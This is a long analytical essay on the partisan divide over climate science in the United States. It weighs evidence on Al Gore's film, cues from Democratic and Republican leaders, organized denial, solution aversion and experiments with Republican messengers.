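| The news exaggerates its seriousness | 52 | 59 | 72 |

In the two years after the film came out, Republicans became slightly more skeptical on some questions and slightly more concerned on others. With roughly 300 Republicans in each survey, none of these changes is clearly larger than chance would produce. The largest was a seven-point rise, to 59 percent, in the share who thought the news exaggerated the problem. That rise might reflect fatigue with Gore, but the share had also been 59 percent in 2004, before the film came out. The share who worried a great deal rose to 24 percent in 2007, then fell back.

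Between 2008 and 2010, Republicans became much more skeptical on every question. Gore's documentary had come out in 2006, and Barack Obama had since become the country's most prominent Democrat. Congress was debating a climate bill during a deep recession, and conservative groups were campaigning hard against the bill. Any of these is a more natural explanation for the sudden change than the film. The change could have been a delayed reaction to Gore, since opponents of the bill could draw on years of hostility toward him, but something else would have had to trigger it.

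Gore's own explanation also doesn't fit the dates. He told NPR that bipartisan support for climate action was strong after the film and ended because of *Citizens United*, the January 2010 Supreme Court decision that let corporations spend unlimited sums on elections. But the share of Republicans who thought the effects of warming had begun had already fallen from 42 to 32 percent between March 2008 and March 2009.

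The timing is evidence against the film as a cause of the partisan gap, but it is weaker evidence against Gore as a cause, because he had been a national figure on climate since the early 1990s. Part of the earlier gap opened during the Kyoto campaign, in which he was prominent. But the gap kept growing after he left office, from 12 points in 2001 to 23 in 2005. Over those years the Republican share fell from 49 to 41 percent, while President Bush, a Republican, rejected the Kyoto treaty. Republicans may have been following Bush rather than reacting against Gore.

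### How much one messenger can explain

Some researchers think the evidence shows that Gore did not polarize the climate debate. The sociologist Robert Brulle and his colleagues combined many surveys into a quarterly index of public concern about climate change, starting in 2002, and tested what made it rise and fall. More frequent mention of the film in the New York Times was associated with greater concern. The strongest influences were statements by Democrats in Congress, which raised concern, and Republican votes in Congress, which lowered it. In an interview with Romm, published as *“Exciting” Public Opinion Study Debunks Claim Al Gore Polarized the Climate Debate*, Brulle said the results should "close down forever the idea that Al Gore caused the partisan polarization."

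The results can't show whether the parties moved apart, because the index measures the concern of the public as a whole. If Democrats become much more worried and Republicans slightly less so, the index rises even though the gap between them widens. The results suggest that the film raised concern overall, and that the actions of party leaders in Congress mattered more. Both findings are compatible with some backlash among Republicans.

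Properly testing Gore's influence would require following the same Republicans over time, to see whether those who disliked him most before the film became more skeptical than otherwise similar Republicans who didn't mind him. Polls that interview different people each year can't show this, or what would have happened if a scientist or a Republican senator had made the film. The evidence is consistent with a modest backlash against Gore, but it does not support the claim that he was the main cause of the split.

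Changing the messenger might not have helped for long, because opponents also influence who becomes the face of an issue. Fox featured Gore far more prominently in its climate stories than the newspapers or networks did. Critics of climate action still invoke him. In an October 2025 podcast episode with over a million views on YouTube, Joe Rogan and his guests brought up Gore and the film a dozen times, according to Yale Climate Connections' *A look back at ‘An Inconvenient Truth,’ 20 years later* (2026). Rogan falsely claimed that Gore had predicted everyone would be dead by now.

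## Did Democratic messengers turn Republicans against climate science?

Al Gore was the best-known Democrat calling for climate action, but Republicans heard similar calls from many other Democrats. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested whether Democratic politicians as a group had made Republicans more skeptical of climate science. They compared years of polls with news coverage, ran an experiment, and concluded that Democratic politicians had provoked a backlash.

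### Matching polls to news stories

Pollsters have rarely kept the same wording for long when asking Americans about climate change. Merkley and Stecula combined 172 poll questions into a quarterly index of skepticism from 2001 to 2014, with a yearly version that goes back to 1986. They also tracked skepticism among Republicans separately.

Researchers usually build such an index by comparing each question only with its own earlier results. Suppose one pollster finds that the share of people who doubt human-caused warming rose from 40 to 44 percent over a year, while another, whose question is worded differently, finds a rise from 20 to 22 percent. The levels differ, but both rose by a tenth, so the index rises by a tenth. With many questions, the index averages the changes and gives more weight to questions that tend to move with the rest.

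Merkley and Stecula then used a computer to search climate stories in the New York Times and the Washington Post for party cues. For each period, they measured the share of stories with a cue from Democrats and the share with a hostile cue from Republicans, meaning one that opposed climate science or climate action.

To compare the two records, they used a Granger test, which asks whether one series helps to predict another. In its simplest form, the prediction looks like this:

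skepticism this quarter = a + b × skepticism last quarter + c × Democratic cues last quarter + error

Skepticism last quarter predicts skepticism this quarter well. If adding last quarter's Democratic cues clearly improves the prediction, so that c is unlikely to be zero, then Democratic cues "Granger-cause" skepticism. This makes it less likely that Democrats were only responding to skepticism that had already grown. But the test can't rule out a third factor that affects the cues first and skepticism later. For example, a falling barometer Granger-causes storms without actually causing them, because a drop in air pressure moves the barometer before the storm arrives.

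Merkley and Stecula found that when the share of stories with Democratic cues rose by 10 percentage points, Republican skepticism rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. The same rise in hostile Republican cues was associated with an increase of 0.4. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of the skepticism index from its average, so these are moderate changes. A 10-point rise is large, given that Gore appeared in only 13 percent of major newspapers' climate stories in the year his film came out.

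Each percentage-point increase in hostile Republican cues was therefore associated with slightly more skepticism than the same increase in Democratic cues. Democratic cues could still have added more skepticism in total if they became much more common. Suppose, hypothetically, that they spread from 10 to 30 percent of stories, while hostile Republican cues spread from 5 to 10 percent. By Merkley and Stecula's estimates, the Democratic increase would be associated with 0.6 standard deviations of extra skepticism and the Republican increase with 0.2. The argument therefore depends heavily on counting both kinds of cue correctly.

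Stecuła, who had studied news coverage with Merkley in *Party elites or manufactured doubt?* (2018), was later a lead author of a review, *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (Stecuła, Cook and colleagues, 2025). According to the review, American news coverage after *An Inconvenient Truth* focused mainly on Democratic messages, which consistently supported climate science. Republican messages were fewer and more ambiguous until the Tea Party, a populist movement within the Republican Party, emerged in 2009. But the review also says that Republican politicians began to deny climate change explicitly after the Kyoto Protocol, more than a decade earlier. Both statements can be true only if the news outlets in these studies gave little space to the Republicans who denied climate change.

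### What two newspapers can't show

The New York Times and the Washington Post are a poor record of what Republicans heard, because many Republicans got their news from Fox or talk radio, which the count doesn't include. National newspapers have also increased their climate coverage much faster than smaller outlets in America's heartland, Clark reports in *Study Reveals Increasing Polarization in Climate Change Coverage*.

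Other newsrooms often follow the big national papers, so the count may still be a fairly good measure of when Democrats were prominent. It is less likely to capture how conservatives responded. If radio hosts attacked climate science whenever Democrats were in the news, the model's estimate of the Democrats' effect would include skepticism that the hosts had produced.

Timing is another problem. The quarterly record covers 14 years, or 56 quarters, with only one change of president and one deep recession, which came close together. Democrats also said more about climate change in those years. Statistical controls can do little to separate the effects of causes that coincided and occurred only once.

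The recession probably explains some of the change. In Gallup's surveys, belief in human causes fell 15 points among Republicans between 2007 and 2010, but it also fell 7 points among Democrats, who had no reason to react against their own leaders. If whatever changed Democrats' minds had the same effect on Republicans, it would account for 7 of the 15 points, and only the other 8 would need a partisan explanation.

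Obama's presidency may also have changed Republicans' views for reasons unrelated to what he said about the climate. Stecuła and colleagues describe research suggesting that climate change became more closely associated with race during those years, because many voters saw Obama's whole agenda through race. A white Democrat making the same speeches might have met less resistance.

### The experiment

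Merkley and Stecula tried to avoid these problems with an experiment on 2,970 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned participants to six groups that saw different party cues or none. One group saw a consensus cue, a signal that leaders of both parties hold the same position.

A cue from Democrats in favor of climate action made strong Republicans more skeptical by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hostile cue from Republicans had the same effect, and both cues together raised skepticism by 0.09. The consensus cue removed the backlash, but it did not make strong Republicans less skeptical than they would have been with no cue.

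These effects are small. On a question with five possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree," a change of 0.06 is equivalent to about a quarter of strong Republicans moving one step. The effects also come from a small part of the sample, since only some of the roughly 495 people in each group were strong Republicans. Mechanical Turk users tend to be younger and more Democratic than the country as a whole. Older Republicans are more skeptical about climate change and may react differently.

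Still, this is evidence of backlash on climate change itself, and random assignment rules out the recession and the presidency as explanations. The result also differs from Nicholson's experiment on candidates' endorsements, in which only the opposing party's candidate changed people's views. Here, Democrats and Republicans had equally large effects.

It is less clear why a Democratic cue had this effect. A Republican may dislike agreeing with Democrats. Or she may reason that if Democrats are campaigning on climate change, the Republican leaders she trusts probably oppose it, in which case the cue only reminds her of her own party's position. The two cues together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. This would make sense if the cues conveyed some of the same information, but a difference of 0.03 could also be chance.

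The consensus cue would prevent backlash under either explanation, by offsetting a Republican's dislike of the Democrats with support from people she trusts or by correcting her guess about where her own party stood. Adding Republicans to a Democratic message prevented backlash but did not persuade strong Republicans, perhaps because one brief message is too little to undo years of hearing the opposite.

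Backlash can also occur without a Democratic messenger. In an experiment by Zhou (2016), Republicans who saw messages in favor of climate action were more opposed to government action, and less willing to act themselves, than Republicans who saw none. They were also more certain of their views. These effects were two to three times as large among the roughly one-third of Republicans who were highly interested in politics. By then, politically interested Republicans may have associated the subject with Democrats, whoever delivered the message.

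### Did Republicans simply follow their own leaders?

Republican voters could have become skeptical of climate science because Republican politicians did. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared conservatives' doubts about climate change with their doubts about evolution. If conservatives doubted climate science only because they distrusted scientists, the same kinds of conservatives should also doubt evolution. Instead, the amount of political news conservatives followed was perhaps the best predictor of their climate skepticism, but it had no influence on their rejection of evolution. Political news contained many cues about climate change and few about evolution.

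Tesler also found that in the 1990s, before the media treated climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. This is hard to explain if conservative values lead naturally to climate skepticism, since attentive conservatives had those values then too. It fits Zaller's model, because people can only follow a cue after politicians have given one.

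Tesler compared the United States with other countries and found that it was the only one where interest in politics significantly predicted both skepticism among conservatives and belief among liberals. This is presumably because politicians in the other countries disagreed less about the climate.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of Republican cues from that of Democratic ones. A conservative who followed the news closely heard Republicans dispute climate science and Democrats defend it, and either could have made her more skeptical. Tesler's more specific survey experiment suggests that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. It also suggests that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about evolution.

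Tesler's result is more hopeful than Merkley and Stecula's, whose consensus cue did not reduce skepticism. The results may differ because Tesler's is for Americans in general, while Merkley and Stecula's is for strong Republicans, who are probably the hardest people to persuade.

The best non-experimental evidence comes from elections for governor. Meyer (2018), in *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism*, tested whether Republicans are more skeptical of climate change when their state has a Republican governor. Meyer compared opinion in states where the Republican barely won with opinion in states where the Democrat barely won, a method called regression discontinuity. These states should be very similar, whereas states that elect Republicans by 20 points differ in many ways from states that elect Democrats by 20 points.

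He used surveys of 8,680 people from 2008 to 2015, which asked whether there was solid evidence that the earth had warmed over the previous four decades. Overall, 85 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans said there was. The share of Republicans who said so was 11 to 16 points lower when a Republican narrowly won than when a Democrat did, depending on the method. Democrats' answers did not clearly differ between the two cases.

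Republican governors often gave voters a cue to follow. A 2014 count that Meyer cites found that 15 of the 29 Republican governors openly denied climate science, while no Democratic governor did. The effect on Republicans was larger, at 16 to 20 points, when Meyer looked only at governors who had been in office for at least a year. He found no sign that the outcome of a close election was related to what people in the state had believed beforehand, so the states seem to have been comparable.

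Even so, Meyer's preferred estimate of 13.5 points is suspiciously large. It is close to the whole decline among Republicans nationwide between 2007 and 2010, and it seems unlikely that a governor alone could do so much. The margin of error is at least 11 points in either direction. Meyer had thousands of respondents but far fewer close elections, and everyone in a state shares the same governor. An analysis that allows for this gives a smaller effect of about 9.5 points.

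The results are also less clear for the belief that humans are causing the warming. Republicans were again more skeptical under Republican governors, but Democrats may have been too, and the difference between the parties could be due to chance. If Democrats did become more skeptical under a Republican governor, they were not following their own party. Meyer suggests that a new governor might change the tone of local news coverage, which would reach voters of both parties.

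Meyer's results also bear on Democratic messengers, though he does not discuss this. He compares Republican governors with Democratic ones, and Republicans were *less* skeptical when a Democrat had narrowly won than when a Republican had. If Democratic officials generally drove Republicans away from climate science, the difference should have gone the other way. Any backlash against Democratic governors was smaller than the effect of having a Republican in office. These governors may have talked too little about climate change to provoke anyone, or been too little known outside their states to arouse the hostility that a president does.

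*Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, a study of eight countries, found that right-leaning politicians believed in human-caused warming even less than right-leaning citizens did. Such a gap would be expected if politicians lead their voters' opinions rather than only repeat them, although it could also arise because parties choose candidates from among their most committed members.

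### Organized climate denial

Another explanation focuses on the companies that stood to lose from climate policy. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright have studied for decades how conservative think tanks, often with industry money, worked to cast doubt on climate science. They argue that this campaign helped defeat the Kyoto treaty in the United States.

Stecuła and colleagues cite an analysis of 91 of these organizations that found a combined annual income of just over $900 million in the early 2000s, much of it with ties to the fossil fuel industry. They spent less than that on climate change, because many also worked on taxes, health care and other issues. The sociologist Justin Farrell examined about 40,000 texts that 164 organizations produced between 1993 and 2013. In a 2016 paper, he reported that organizations with corporate funding were more likely to have produced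 material meant to polarize the issue.

Experiments suggest that this kind of material influences people who see it. In one that Stecuła and colleagues describe, people learned that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming, but also read misinformation that disputed the agreement. Their estimate of how many scientists agree did not significantly change, so the misinformation had canceled out the accurate information. But the order can matter. In another experiment, accurate information still had an effect if people received it after the misinformation.

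Merkley and Stecula object that most people never saw the misinformation campaign's material. They made this case in an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, whose founders had already blamed Gore's film for dividing the parties. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* quotes them as finding little evidence that the campaign "directly reached or influenced the public" in a meaningful way. They wrote that climate change deniers appeared in no more than 25 percent of news articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014. In Zaller's terms, few people received the message, though it may have been easy to accept.

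George Marshall, founder of the climate communication group Climate Outreach, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*. He thought 25 percent was a lot of attention for people who were wrong about the science. He also objected to counting the two sides' appearances as if they were equally persuasive, because scientists tend to speak cautiously and technically, while deniers can choose the most compelling story and tell it with complete confidence.

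Marshall's other point is more damaging because it concerns where the messages appeared. He had interviewed many professional climate deniers, and one told him that while environmentalists were writing reports, "We were all across conservative talk radio. Day and night." The denier was boasting about his own work, but a study of newspapers would miss the talk radio audience he describes.

The word "directly" also matters in Merkley and Stecula's claim. A think tank can reach voters indirectly by supplying arguments to Republican senators and radio hosts, who reach them every day. In a study of news coverage, those arguments would look like Republican cues even if an oil company had paid for the research behind them. Evidence that voters follow Republican leaders is therefore compatible with organized denial, and may even show how it worked.

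Marshall agreed with Merkley and Stecula about much of the rest. He wrote that environmentalists had combined climate change with social justice and self-denial in a story bound to please their own supporters, and had taken little interest in other people's concerns. He doubted that causes could be separated as neatly as the research implied, since politicians and the media respond to each other and to the public. He also thought that vanity and missionary zeal, more than oil money, drove the deniers he had met, in which case cutting off the money would not have silenced them.

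### Dislike of the remedies

Some conservatives may doubt climate science because they dislike what governments propose to do about it. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this solution aversion. In an experiment they published in 2014, Republicans read a scientific forecast of rising temperatures and a possible remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or other government regulation, 22 percent accepted the forecast, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market innovation in green technology. Similarly, liberals who favored gun control were more likely to play down violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

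The rise in acceptance from 22 to 55 percent is much larger than any effect in Merkley and Stecula's experiment. It also fits Stecuła and colleagues' report that, across many studies, belief in free markets is one of the strongest predictors of climate denial. They add that between 2000 and 2020, opponents of climate action gradually shifted from disputing the science to attacking the proposed solutions, which would make little sense if voters cared only about the science.

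But solution aversion can't easily explain why the parties moved apart when they did. Republicans already disliked regulation in 1997, when their views on warming were close to those of Democrats. Solution aversion also can't easily explain why carbon taxes are, as Stecuła and colleagues note, considerably less popular among Republicans than among Democrats. Many economists consider these taxes a market-friendly way to cut emissions, since they leave companies free to decide how.

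A carbon tax is both a tax and a market-based policy, and most voters have no reason to think about which description is better, so party leaders can decide for them. In experiments that Stecuła and colleagues describe, both Democrats and Republicans supported carbon taxes and cap-and-trade more when they heard that their own party had proposed them. People may therefore dislike a remedy partly because of party cues.

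Differences between countries suggest that money matters as well as ideology. According to Stecuła and colleagues, left and right are furthest apart on climate change in countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels, such as the United States, Australia and Brazil, and the divide is weaker or absent in countries that depend on them less. German conservatives also believe in free markets, but all of Germany's mainstream parties came to accept the scientific consensus. The pattern is consistent with both organized denial and ordinary self-interest, because large fossil fuel industries can pay for campaigns and also employ many voters who would lose from climate policy.

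As with Gore's film, Republicans who become more skeptical after hearing a Democrat may be reacting to the policy rather than the messenger. An experiment would have to vary both to separate their effects, with some Republicans hearing a Democrat propose free-market remedies and others hearing a Republican propose regulation.

### Democrats' reaction to Trump

If hearing the other party's position causes backlash, Democrats should react against Republicans as well. Sun, Shen and Kejriwal (2025), in *Backlash or reinforcement?*, studied how the link between party and climate beliefs changed with Donald Trump's first inauguration in 2017. After controlling for social background, they found that his administration's opposition to climate policy appeared to strengthen belief in climate change among Democrats and independents, while Republicans' beliefs stayed largely the same.

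This result resembles Merkley and Stecula's with the parties reversed, and it fits the sharp rise in Democrats' concern that Gallup recorded in the year to early 2017. It also suggests that an opponent can help a cause, since a president who attacked climate policy seems to have increased belief in climate change among Democrats more than he increased skepticism among Republicans.

However, the inauguration happened only once and affected the whole country, so there is no unaffected group of Americans to compare with. The change among independents is also harder to explain by party loyalty, because they have no opposing party to react against. They may have been responding to what the government did. Political scientists have often found that public opinion works like a thermostat: people want more of a policy when the government cuts it back and less when the government expands it.

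The same could be true of Republicans in 2009. A Republican who thought the government was doing about enough on climate change under George W. Bush could reasonably have thought it was about to do too much under Obama. That would explain a fall in support for new climate laws without any hostility to the messenger. It explains less well why fewer Republicans said that warming had begun, because that question doesn't depend on who is president.

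### Explanations that can be true together

Most of these explanations describe different steps in one process. Companies with a lot to lose helped pay for arguments against climate science. Republican politicians and conservative media repeated the arguments, and voters who disliked regulation found them easy to believe. Calls for action from Democrats made it even clearer which side a Republican was supposed to be on. Stecuła and colleagues similarly think that misinformation campaigns would probably have failed if people had not been motivated to believe them.

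The explanations conflict only if one of them is said to account for nearly all of the divide. Ideology alone can't explain a divide that was barely visible in 1997 and is much weaker in some other countries. Merkley and Stecula don't attribute it to Democrats alone either. They write that Republican denial was "also very much a reaction" to Democrats' calls for action, which allows for the influence of Republican leaders.

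Republican leaders probably mattered more than Democratic messengers. Their hostile cues had at least as much effect as Democratic cues in both parts of Merkley and Stecula's own study, and Meyer found that Republicans were less skeptical under Democratic governors. Democratic messengers could have mattered more only if voters heard from them far more often, and a count from two newspapers is weak evidence of that.

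The blame may be impossible to divide between the two parties. Suppose a Republican who hears a Democrat's message becomes more skeptical only if she believes that her own leaders disagree with it. Removing either the Democratic message or the Republican opposition would then prevent the backlash. The result for Merkley and Stecula's consensus cue fits this account, because strong Republicans did not react against Democrats when Republican leaders agreed with the Democrats.

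## Republicans who spoke for climate action

The consensus cue experiment suggests that strong Republicans stop reacting against Democrats once Republican leaders agree with the Democrats. If so, climate advocates needed Republicans who would speak up. Several did between 2000 and 2018, including Senator John McCain of Arizona, who became his party's presidential nominee.

### McCain's bills with Lieberman

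McCain took up climate change because students kept asking him about it. Before the 2000 New Hampshire primary, two environmental groups recruited activists to go to every candidate's rallies and ask, "What is your plan?" According to Inside Climate News, the organizers remember that every candidate except McCain ignored them, including Al Gore. McCain had no plan, and he said so that May when he opened the first of three Senate hearings on climate science. He later asked Joe Lieberman, a Democrat who had just been Gore's running mate, to work on a bill with him.

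McCain and Lieberman's Climate Stewardship Act would have used cap-and-trade to bring carbon dioxide emissions back to 2000 levels by 2010. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003) cites an MIT study that put the cost at about $20 per household. President Bush opposed mandatory cuts, and Jim Inhofe wanted the bill sent to his own committee, where it would have died. The two senators got a vote only by holding up an energy bill that the leaders of both parties wanted.

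On October 30, 2003, the Senate rejected the act by 55 votes to 43. Six Republicans voted for it and 45 against, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003). Ten Democrats also voted no. Activists were still encouraged, because some opponents in both parties said they accepted the science and wanted a different bill. These included Chuck Hagel and Robert Byrd, who had led the Senate's 1997 vote against the Kyoto treaty.

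The near miss also alarmed the bill's opponents. Business groups and fossil fuel interests formed a coalition to lobby mainly against the bill, and Lieberman recalls that their campaign turned "cap and trade" into "tax and trade." In June 2005 the Senate rejected a revised version by 60 to 38. The best breakdown of the vote comes from an opponent, Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that fights climate regulation. His *McLieberman vote tallies, 6-05* (Ebell, 2005) lists the same six Republicans in favor and all seven newly elected Republican senators against. Three of the seven held seats that Democratic supporters of the 2003 bill had left or lost. Four Democrats also switched to no, by Ebell's account because the revised bill included incentives for nuclear power. The incentives didn't win over any Republicans, although they might have been expected to appeal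 to them.

McCain's campaign also had little visible effect on Republican voters. In Gallup's surveys, the share who said the effects of warming had begun barely changed between 2001 and 2007, though it might have fallen further without him. In early 2008, McCain, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton all supported cap-and-trade, so the next president seemed likely to sign a climate law. This was probably the closest American leaders have come to giving voters a consensus cue on climate policy. Yet the share of Republicans who said the effects of warming had begun fell sharply over the following year.

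By then, though, McCain had stopped calling for climate action. He gave his last speech doing so in May 2008, a few weeks after securing the nomination, and soon afterward said he would not impose a mandatory cap "at this time." With gasoline above $4 a gallon, he called for more offshore drilling. He missed the vote on that year's cap-and-trade bill, as did Obama and Clinton. His past work won him little support from environmentalists. The Sierra Club and the League of Conservation Voters endorsed Obama, and Gore told the Democratic convention that McCain had let his party "browbeat him" into dropping mandatory limits.

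In 2009 McCain called the House climate bill "a 1,400-page monstrosity," a remark reported by Politico and quoted in The New Republic's *The Final Descent Of John McCain*. By then, a conservative former congressman was challenging him for his Senate seat and running even with him. Samuelsohn (2010), in *Challenged Back Home on His Right, McCain Stays Away From Climate Bill*, expected the primary to keep McCain away from the issue for months. In March 2010, while campaigning for another Republican, McCain called climate research "an inexact science," according to Grist (2010).

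McCain began to retreat on climate in 2008, before he had a challenger, so the primary can't be the whole explanation. Politico's sources also pointed to the departure of aides who knew the subject. But the primary gave him a strong reason not to return to the issue, and he never again led a push for a climate law. He kept his seat until his death in 2018.

### The Pelosi-Gingrich advertisement

In April 2008, Gore's advocacy group began showing a television advertisement in which Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, sat on a sofa beside Newt Gingrich, a Republican former Speaker. They said that they didn't often agree but both thought the country had to act on climate change, though neither mentioned a particular law.

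A year later Gingrich testified in Congress against the Waxman-Markey bill, though a person can oppose cap-and-trade and still want action on climate change. He reversed his position in 2011, when he was seeking the Republican presidential nomination and his rivals' supporters were using the sofa footage against him. He called the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in recent years.

Gore's group had wanted the ad to show Republicans that one of their own leaders took climate change seriously. Three years later, the same footage was useful to Gingrich's opponents because it showed him next to Pelosi. Republicans following the primary also heard him say he regretted the ad, which gave them a cue against climate action from one of their own leaders.

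### Bob Inglis

Bob Inglis represented a heavily Republican district in South Carolina from 1993 to 1999 and again from 2005 to 2011. During his first period in Congress he called climate change "hooey." He said in 2015 that he had not looked into the science. "All I knew was that Al Gore was for it," he said, and that was reason enough for him to be against it. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) opens with this account.

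Inglis's account is about as clear a description of backlash as a politician is likely to give, and it concerns the 1990s, long before Gore's film. But he gave it while campaigning to change other Republicans' minds, and a story about overcoming a thoughtless prejudice suits that purpose. He may have had better reasons at the time than he now remembers.

Inglis's son persuaded him to reconsider, telling him to "clean up your act on the environment." Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee also helped, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*. Inglis voted against the Democrats' Waxman-Markey bill, which he considered a big tax increase. He proposed instead a carbon tax whose revenue would pay for payroll tax cuts, so that the government would not grow. Research on solution aversion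 suggests that this kind of proposal suited a Republican audience.

Inglis lost the 2010 primary runoff to Trey Gowdy, a Tea Party conservative, by roughly 70 percent to 30. He has said that he "committed various heresies," of which climate change was one. He had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout and opposed Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq, and many incumbents struggled that year. His defeat therefore doesn't show that Republicans lose their seats for speaking up about climate change, though a nervous colleague might still have drawn that lesson.

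Inglis has campaigned on climate change ever since, through a group now called RepublicEN that makes a conservative case for action. He told Van Boven and colleagues that Democrats like his story for the wrong reason, because it seems to confirm "how dumb conservatives are."

### The Climate Solutions Caucus

In 2016 two House members from Florida, Republican Carlos Curbelo and Democrat Ted Deutch, founded the Climate Solutions Caucus. Members had to join in pairs, one from each party, so neither could dominate it. By 2018 it had about 90 members.

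Volunteers from Citizens' Climate Lobby, which promotes a carbon tax, helped recruit Republicans and were careful in how they approached them. Van Boven and colleagues retell a newspaper's account of a meeting where volunteers thanked a Republican congressman for his service in Iraq before they brought up the climate. He told them, "You guys are not normal," and signed on.

Joining the caucus committed members to very little. In July 2018 the House voted on a resolution that called a carbon tax harmful to the economy. Only six Republicans opposed it. The caucus had more than 40 Republican members, so most of its Republicans must have voted for the resolution or stayed away. Curbelo, one of the six, introduced a carbon tax bill a few days later, but it did not pass.

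Curbelo lost his seat that November, and around half of the caucus's Republicans lost or retired before the next Congress. Unlike Inglis, Curbelo lost to a Democrat, in a district that Hillary Clinton had carried easily in 2016. Concern about climate change helps a Republican in a seat like that, so many of the caucus's members came from such seats. These are also the first seats the party loses in a bad year. Republicans who speak up in safe seats risk losing a primary, while those in competitive seats may lose the general election whatever they say about the climate.

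### Experiments with Republican messengers

The experiments are more encouraging. In 2014, Van Boven and colleagues surveyed 1,056 people about a proposal in Congress to put a price on carbon. Some read about cap-and-trade, which is associated with Democrats, and others about a tax like the one Inglis proposed. Half of each group read that House Democrats had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and the other half read the reverse. The table shows average support on a scale from −3 to +3.

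| | Democrats propose | Republicans propose |
|---|---|---|
| Support among Democrats | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Support among Republicans | −0.07 | 0.67 |
| Difference | 1.52 | 0.18 |

With Republican sponsors, the difference between the parties almost disappeared. This effect showed no detectable difference between cap-and-trade and a tax, so Inglis's more conservative remedy gained no special advantage among Republicans. But Republican sponsors made the policy only slightly more popular overall, because support fell among Democrats almost as much as it rose among Republicans. If the two parties count equally, average support was 0.69 with Democratic sponsors and 0.76 with Republican ones.

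The participants always learned both parties' positions, so the results can't separate the effects of in-party and out-party cues. They also don't show what happens when leaders of both parties agree. *Elite influence on public attitudes about climate policy*, a review of this research by Van Boven and Sherman (2021), describes an Australian experiment that comes closer to showing this. Green and conservative voters disagreed less about an emissions trading plan when they learned that both of Australia's main parties supported it. The review also covers an experiment on a real carbon tax proposal in Washington state. Both parties had supporters and opponents of the tax, so the researchers could vary the cues without inventing any. Democrats supported the tax more than Republicans did whichever cues they read, but the difference was smaller when people read about its Republican supporters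 and Democratic opponents.

In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) tested Republicans as a source of facts. In the main experiment, 1,338 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read an article in which Inhofe disputed climate science. The article either ended there or continued with a correction from scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. The corrections used nearly the same words, so any difference in their effect should come from the source.

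Republicans and independents found the Republican correction most persuasive. Its advantage was greatest on the seriousness of climate change, where it did as much as 15 percent better than the scientists' correction, the researchers write in The Monkey Cage (2018). Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, so each of the four groups had fewer than 70 of them.

Their pilot study, with 970 people, gives averages for Republicans alone. On a ten-point scale of belief that climate change exists, Republicans who read no correction scored 6.4. Those who read the Democrats' correction scored 6.5, the scientists' 7.2 and the Republican politicians' 7.6. The Republican politicians' correction clearly did better than no correction, but its lead over the scientists' could easily be chance in groups this small. The Democrats' correction seems to have had no effect, not even the small backlash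 that Merkley and Stecula found.

A later experiment gives less support for using Republican messengers. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) compared ordinary corrections about climate change, Covid-19 and vaccines with ones that cited a scientific consensus. Adding an endorsement from the reader's own party did not make the consensus version work better than an ordinary correction. Readers found the consensus version less credible when the other party endorsed it. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for avoiding messengers from the opposing party than for seeking out messengers from the reader's own.

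### Conservative advertisements in Missouri and Georgia

Participants in these experiments paid attention because researchers had asked them to. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested conservative messengers in online advertisements, which people could scroll past. The advertisements ran for a month in the summer of 2019 in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. The researchers randomly chose which zip codes would get them, and a firm aimed them at conservatives with middling views on climate change.

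The videos featured Inglis; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; the head of a centrist think tank; and Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian. Keys said that rising seas were affecting at least 19 military bases. People in the chosen zip codes received about seven videos on average, according to The Journalist's Resource.

The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterward, including 540 Republicans. Among Republicans in the group that got the advertisements, 40 percent said global warming was real, compared with 33 percent in the group that didn't. Republicans in the advertisement group were also more likely to say that humans were causing it (29 versus 19 percent) and that it would harm future generations (41 versus 25 percent). Democrats moved in the same direction by smaller amounts, so the conservative messengers did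 not put them off.

With around 270 Republicans in each group, the margin of error on these differences is about 8 points. The 7-point difference could be chance, but the 16-point one almost certainly isn't, and 16 points is a very large effect for seven online videos. The researchers had helped to make the videos, and the funders listed in Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* include a public relations firm, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the study. The study also can't show how much the messengers mattered, because nobody saw a Democrat make the same points. A video about military bases might have worked with any speaker.

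### Who bears the cost

Politicians who took the same position as the messengers in these experiments mostly gave it up or left Congress. One reason is that they had to decide whether speaking out was worth complaints from donors and attack ads from rivals. The messengers in the experiments didn't face that decision because researchers assigned their statements to them. Benegal and Scruggs quoted a Republican congressman, Chris Smith, as saying that when over 90 percent of the world's scientists agree, "it's time to defer to the experts." Their pilot study attributed the same sentence to a different Republican, Chris Christie, and the main experiment also attributed it to a Democratic senator and a NASA scientist.

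The voters are different too. Experiments measure the average Republican, and Goldberg's advertisements went to the most persuadable Republicans in politically mixed districts. Inglis needed the support of Republican primary voters in one of the more conservative parts of South Carolina. A message can persuade many moderate Republicans and still end a politician's career if it angers the smaller number who choose the nominee.

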